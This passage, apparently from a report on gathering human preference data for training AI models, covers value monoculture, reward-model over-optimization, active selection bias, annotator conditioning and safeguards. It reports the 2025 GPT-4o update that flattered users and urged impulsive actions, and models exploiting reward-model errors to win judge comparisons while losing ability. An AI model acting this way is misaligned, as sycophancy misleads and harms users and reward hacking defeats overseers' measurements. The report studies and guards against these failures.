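| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 92% | 15% |
| 3 | 99% | 1.6% |

In round 3, only about 160 of 10,000 comparisons would let annotators choose between the two styles, although 44% of people still prefer the gentler one. Anchor items would show no drift, because nobody's opinion has changed. With β at 1, 56% of round 2's responses would be blunt, the same as the share of people who prefer them, so the weaker penalty is what overrepresents the majority's preference. Real responses differ in many ways at once, and their range is unlikely to narrow this quickly or neatly.

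### What 21 models left out

Widely used models already offer little variety in the values they express. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose among four responses to each. The researchers had selected three of the responses to span a scale of values, with one at each end and one in the middle. The fourth was the default response of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

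Most of the prompts concerned two scales that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize individual autonomy.

The researchers then had 21 leading models answer the same prompts and used an AI judge to place the answers on the two scales. In every country, substantial numbers of people fell into each of the four combinations of values. In English, all 21 models fell almost entirely into one combination, secular-rational and self-expressive. Only 41% of people's scores were at or above the lowest model's score on both scales. The models leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some moved toward traditional and survival values.

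The 41% figure is rough. Each person judged only about 14 prompts across the two scales, so some of the variation among people is noise, whereas each model's score was averaged over all the prompts. The main analysis also excluded every choice of the default Llama response, which removed some evidence that people liked the usual style. But neither limitation explains why all the models leaned in the same direction.

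This lack of variety limits what annotators can express. If someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and the model never mentions faith, annotators who would want religious comfort cannot choose it. Developers usually generate the candidate responses independently and show annotators at most four. Averaged across the models, only 15% of such sets of four contained a response with traditional values, and 30% contained one with survival values. Making the models choose their words more randomly did not reliably help.

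The researchers' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. In the simplest version, the developer asks one model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values". This raised coverage of traditional values to 60% and of survival values to 53%, although the instruction named neither.

To test whether the added variety helps in training, the researchers made three versions of the PRISM data. One had independent responses from a single Llama model, another had PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third had negatively correlated responses, which came from asking the same Llama model differently. An AI judge chose whichever response better matched a given value, and they trained models on those choices. The fine-tuned models expressed the value better than the original model in about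 70% to 90% of comparisons when trained on the negatively correlated responses, but in not much more than half when trained on either of the other two sets.

The same AI judge supplied the labels and scored the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn a value when the responses vary, but not that it would learn the value as well from real annotators' mixed choices. A developer that asks for diverse values is also limited to the range the model produces, which may omit some views and include others that hardly anyone holds.

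The researchers used the technique to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English. At the start of each conversation, annotators saw three varied responses and one default Llama response. Including the default shows how often people prefer what the model would normally have written. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, and these explanations can show that an annotator wanted something none of the responses offered.

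### Exploiting the reward model's mistakes

Over-optimization occurs when a model exploits errors in the reward model. Collecting comparisons in rounds should limit it, because annotators see the responses that the reward model overrated and reject them, which corrects the next reward model.

In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, this worked only partly. During the first round, the score from the larger model that stood in for annotators fell below zero once the AI model had moved far enough from its starting point. Later rounds avoided that collapse, but some over-optimization remained after four rounds, whichever methods they used.

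Restarting each round's training from the same original model was the most reliable choice. A model that continued from the previous round's version could not recover once it had learned to exploit the reward model, even after the reward model improved. In the example of blunt responses, restarting would also hold their share at 92% instead of letting it rise to 99%. But restarting discards useful training along with the mistakes.

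A developer can easily miss over-optimization if it tests a model with the same judge it trained against. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models to score well with a weak AI judge. The models often won more than 90% of comparisons scored by that judge, but in some runs their accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning dropped by more than 10 points.

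### Letting software choose the comparisons

In active selection, software picks the comparisons whose labels are likely to improve the reward model most. The reward model can predict a result near 50% either because people are evenly divided or because it has been trained on too few similar cases. More labels improve the prediction only in the second case, so simply choosing pairs with predictions near 50% would also select pairs for which more labels don't help. To distinguish the two cases, developers can train several small reward models and check whether their scores differ.

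Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, used such a group of models to choose pairs from responses written by 30 AI models. An AI judge supplied the preferences. They then trained one model to give better responses and a separate reward model, and measured the gain of each on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1:

| Pairs chosen | Gain for the AI model | Gain for the reward model |
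| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses that may be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Probable best with probable worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

For the AI model, the two older methods, in the second and third rows, did worse than random choice. With the new methods, in the last two rows, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better results than 60,000 random ones. The reduction in pairs was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 to match the full dataset collected without active selection.

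These savings are impressive, but pairs that differ greatly in quality may be a poor way to learn about values. Nearly everyone will prefer a good answer to a bad one, so such pairs provide little information about how people split between two good answers in different styles.

Oh and colleagues found no consistent benefit from active selection. Their software chose prompts on which the model was uncertain, then pairs of responses with a large predicted difference, and took about 20 times as long per cycle as random selection. The resulting models did not win significantly more comparisons than those trained on randomly selected data. Active selection did prevent some severe losses of ability in one of the weaker models. The experiments tested only one selection method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and used only AI judges.

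The two studies may differ because Melikidze and colleagues chose among responses from 30 models of very different quality, while Oh and colleagues chose among responses from the model in training, which were probably more alike. Budget size also matters. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that its adaptive method was most useful when the budget was small. A developer should therefore compare active and random selection on part of a round before relying on either.

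### What selection does to the results

Comparisons chosen by software no longer represent the questions that people ask. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 possible comparisons are close, and people choose the cautious response in 50% of the close ones and 80% of the rest. They would then choose it in 74% of all 10,000. If the software picks 800 close comparisons and 200 others, people choose the cautious response in 56% of those.

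*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) proves that weights can remove this bias if every comparison has a known chance of selection above zero. In the example, the chances are 40% and 2.5%, so weighting each label by the inverse of its chance (2.5 or 40) brings the result back to 74%. But by the formula for effective sample size, the 1,000 weighted labels estimate this average only about as precisely as 308 random ones.

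One way to give every comparison a chance of being chosen is to pick at random 10% of the time and otherwise take the software's top-ranked comparison, but this makes the weights very uneven. At the start of a run that labels 1,000 of 10,000 comparisons, Farquhar and colleagues' formula gives a random pick a weight of about 9 and a top-ranked pick a weight of about 0.1. The population estimate then depends almost entirely on the random picks. The weights are usually more even if the software's ranking is turned into probabilities that favor informative comparisons without making any of them nearly certain to be chosen.

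These weights are for estimating what people prefer. Farquhar and colleagues found that the correction could be useless or even harmful in training a neural network, because the bias sometimes helps the network generalize from few examples. Reward models are neural networks, so a developer should test the weights before using them in training. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) also points out that a weighted sample still contains less detail than a random one about the cases the software rarely chose.

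Active selection can also perpetuate a gap in recruitment. Suppose 95% of groups A and B prefer one response but only 20% of group C do, so that 80% of the whole population prefers it. A reward model trained on round 2's unweighted mix of annotators would predict 90%. Software that selects questions with predictions near 50% would then be less likely to put this one to anyone in group C again.

Eckman and colleagues point out that active selection is also incompatible with random item order, the remedy for order effects described earlier, because the software chooses the next item. They knew of no research that considered both which items would most help train the model and how the order affects annotators. Survey researchers have a similar technique, but few use it, partly because of such order effects. A reasonable compromise is for the software to select a batch of comparisons, add some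 random ones and shuffle the whole batch. The order is then random within each batch, though annotators will still have more experience by the later batches.

### How taking part changes people

Survey researchers use the term panel conditioning for changes in people's answers that result from having taken part before. Questions may lead people to think about a topic, discuss it with friends and form firmer opinions. People may also learn shortcuts, or become more or less willing to give answers that reflect badly on them.

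Evidence from surveys is mostly reassuring. Binswanger, Schunk and Toepoel's *Panel Conditioning in Difficult Attitudinal Questions* (2013) reports that new respondents said "don't know" more often than experienced ones, but finds no systematic difference in the preferences the two groups expressed. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* also reports little evidence of errors from panel conditioning in its national panel, although joining the panel seems to have led a few more people to register to vote.

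Results from Australia are more mixed. Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas (2024), in *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes*, followed members of a national panel through four waves of a survey on social cohesion. Their answers became a better measure of two of the five attitudes and a worse measure of one, with no significant change for the other two. People did not become clearly more consistent. They also gave slightly more socially desirable answers over time, although growing trust should in theory have made them more candid. Pennay and colleagues suggest that members may have come to feel attached to the panel. Some of the change could also reflect events in Australia, since the study followed the same people over time.

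Annotators have stronger reasons than panel members to please the people who run the project, who can reject their work or stop inviting them. They also judge similar items for hours, while panel members answer occasional questionnaires. The reassuring survey results may therefore not apply to annotators.

Eckman and colleagues note that practice may make annotators more careful or more bored, and that annotators sometimes rely too heavily on the examples in their guidelines. Such reliance can make a model look better than it is. For example, if the guidelines present a short refusal as a good response, annotators may start to favor short refusals, and the model will learn to produce them. Its score will then rise on any test that annotators labeled under the same guidelines.

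There is little direct evidence on whether annotators adapt to a model's style. Someone who has read thousands of responses full of headings and bullet points may come to expect them, or may grow tired of them. Comparing new and experienced annotators would help, but those who stay may have differed from those who leave from the start. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, an Austrian election study with up to 23 waves, had the same problem. It had no independent fresh samples, so the researchers could only relate answer quality to the number of waves people had completed.

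### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

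The update combined several changes, including some to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had thought each change beneficial by itself. It concluded in an early assessment that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made matters worse because users can favor agreeable responses. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It did not publish figures showing how much each change contributed.

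Several checks missed the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favorable numbers and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

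In responsive-design terms, the ratings were a new protocol. They came from whichever users chose to click and recorded an immediate reaction to one response instead of a comparison between two. OpenAI could have isolated the ratings' effect by training otherwise identical models with and without them, but that would not have been enough, because users in the trial liked the faulty version.

A reference sample might have revealed the problem earlier. Before training on the ratings, OpenAI could have taken pairs of agreeable and candid responses and checked whether the ratings favored the agreeable ones more than the reference sample did. A gap of 15 points would have been a good reason to stop. This check could also fail, since members of the reference sample may enjoy flattery too. Flattery might sway them less if they rated advice written for somebody else, or rated it a week later.

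The control most likely to have worked is a decision rule written beforehand. OpenAI had already discouraged sycophancy in its published principles for model behavior, and its staff had been discussing the risk. They could have measured how often the model endorsed a user's false claim or reckless plan, and agreed to block any update that raised the rate by more than a set amount, a rule that does not depend on users disliking flattery. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavior problems block a release even when user trials look good.

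### Three safeguards for every round

Each of these safeguards covers some of the others' blind spots:

| Safeguard | Can reveal | Can't reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random share of comparisons | Questions that active selection neglects; shrinking variety in the responses | Preferences for responses the model never writes; changes in the annotators |
| Rotation of annotators, with overlap | Effects of experience | Changes that affect new and experienced annotators alike |
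| Reference sample never used for training | Drift; changes in public opinion | Faults that people don't notice or enjoy; sudden changes between surveys |

For the random share, the developer should draw prompts at random from those the target population would write, pair the current model's ordinary responses, and assign annotators at random. If the random share is 10% of a round of 10,000 comparisons, the margin of error for an overall result is about 3 points. A topic that makes up 5% of prompts would get only 50 comparisons, with a margin of about 14 points, so important topics may need a larger share.

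The developer can also use the random share to measure narrowing, by tracking the percentage of its pairs that offer a real difference in style or values. In the earlier example, this would fall from 50% to 15% after one update. To learn about responses that the model no longer writes, the developer needs a second, deliberately varied set, with negatively correlated responses and some from older models. Annotators should also be able to reject all the options and describe what they wanted.

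A developer with 400 annotators could rotate them by replacing 100 each round, so that everyone serves for four rounds and three-quarters of the pool carries over. It can then compare newcomers with people in their fourth round, using anchor items that neither group has seen. With 100 people in each group, this comparison can reliably detect a difference of about 6 points, as in the test of two protocols. Pooling four rounds lowers the detectable difference to about 3 points.

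Because some people leave early, the developer should later repeat the comparison using only newcomers who went on to complete four rounds. A cleaner test is to recruit 300 people together and choose at random which half starts two rounds later. Rotation removes practiced annotators just as they become efficient, so longer terms make sense for specialized work such as medicine or programming, where replacements are hard to find.

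The developer has to keep the reference sample out of training because a reward model that has learned its answers will agree with them, and that agreement would no longer be independent evidence. The same problem develops more slowly if the developer keeps releasing whichever version people in the reference sample like best. The developer should therefore limit how often it uses these results to choose between models, and recruit new people each time. *Health in Germany*, a national health panel, plans to add a new cohort every two years to counter panel conditioning and to reflect changes in the population.

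Besides judging the anchor items, people in the reference sample should compare some of the current model's responses with those of an earlier version. Otherwise, the developer will know whether its annotators have drifted but not whether the population prefers the current model's responses to the earlier ones.

Even newly recruited annotators may have been influenced by the model. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users at the time of the GPT-4o episode, so a popular model can change the tastes of the population whose preferences it is supposed to follow. In the reference sample, such a change would look like a shift in public opinion. Comparing people who use the model with people who don't can give a clue to the cause, but the two groups probably differed before the first group started using it.
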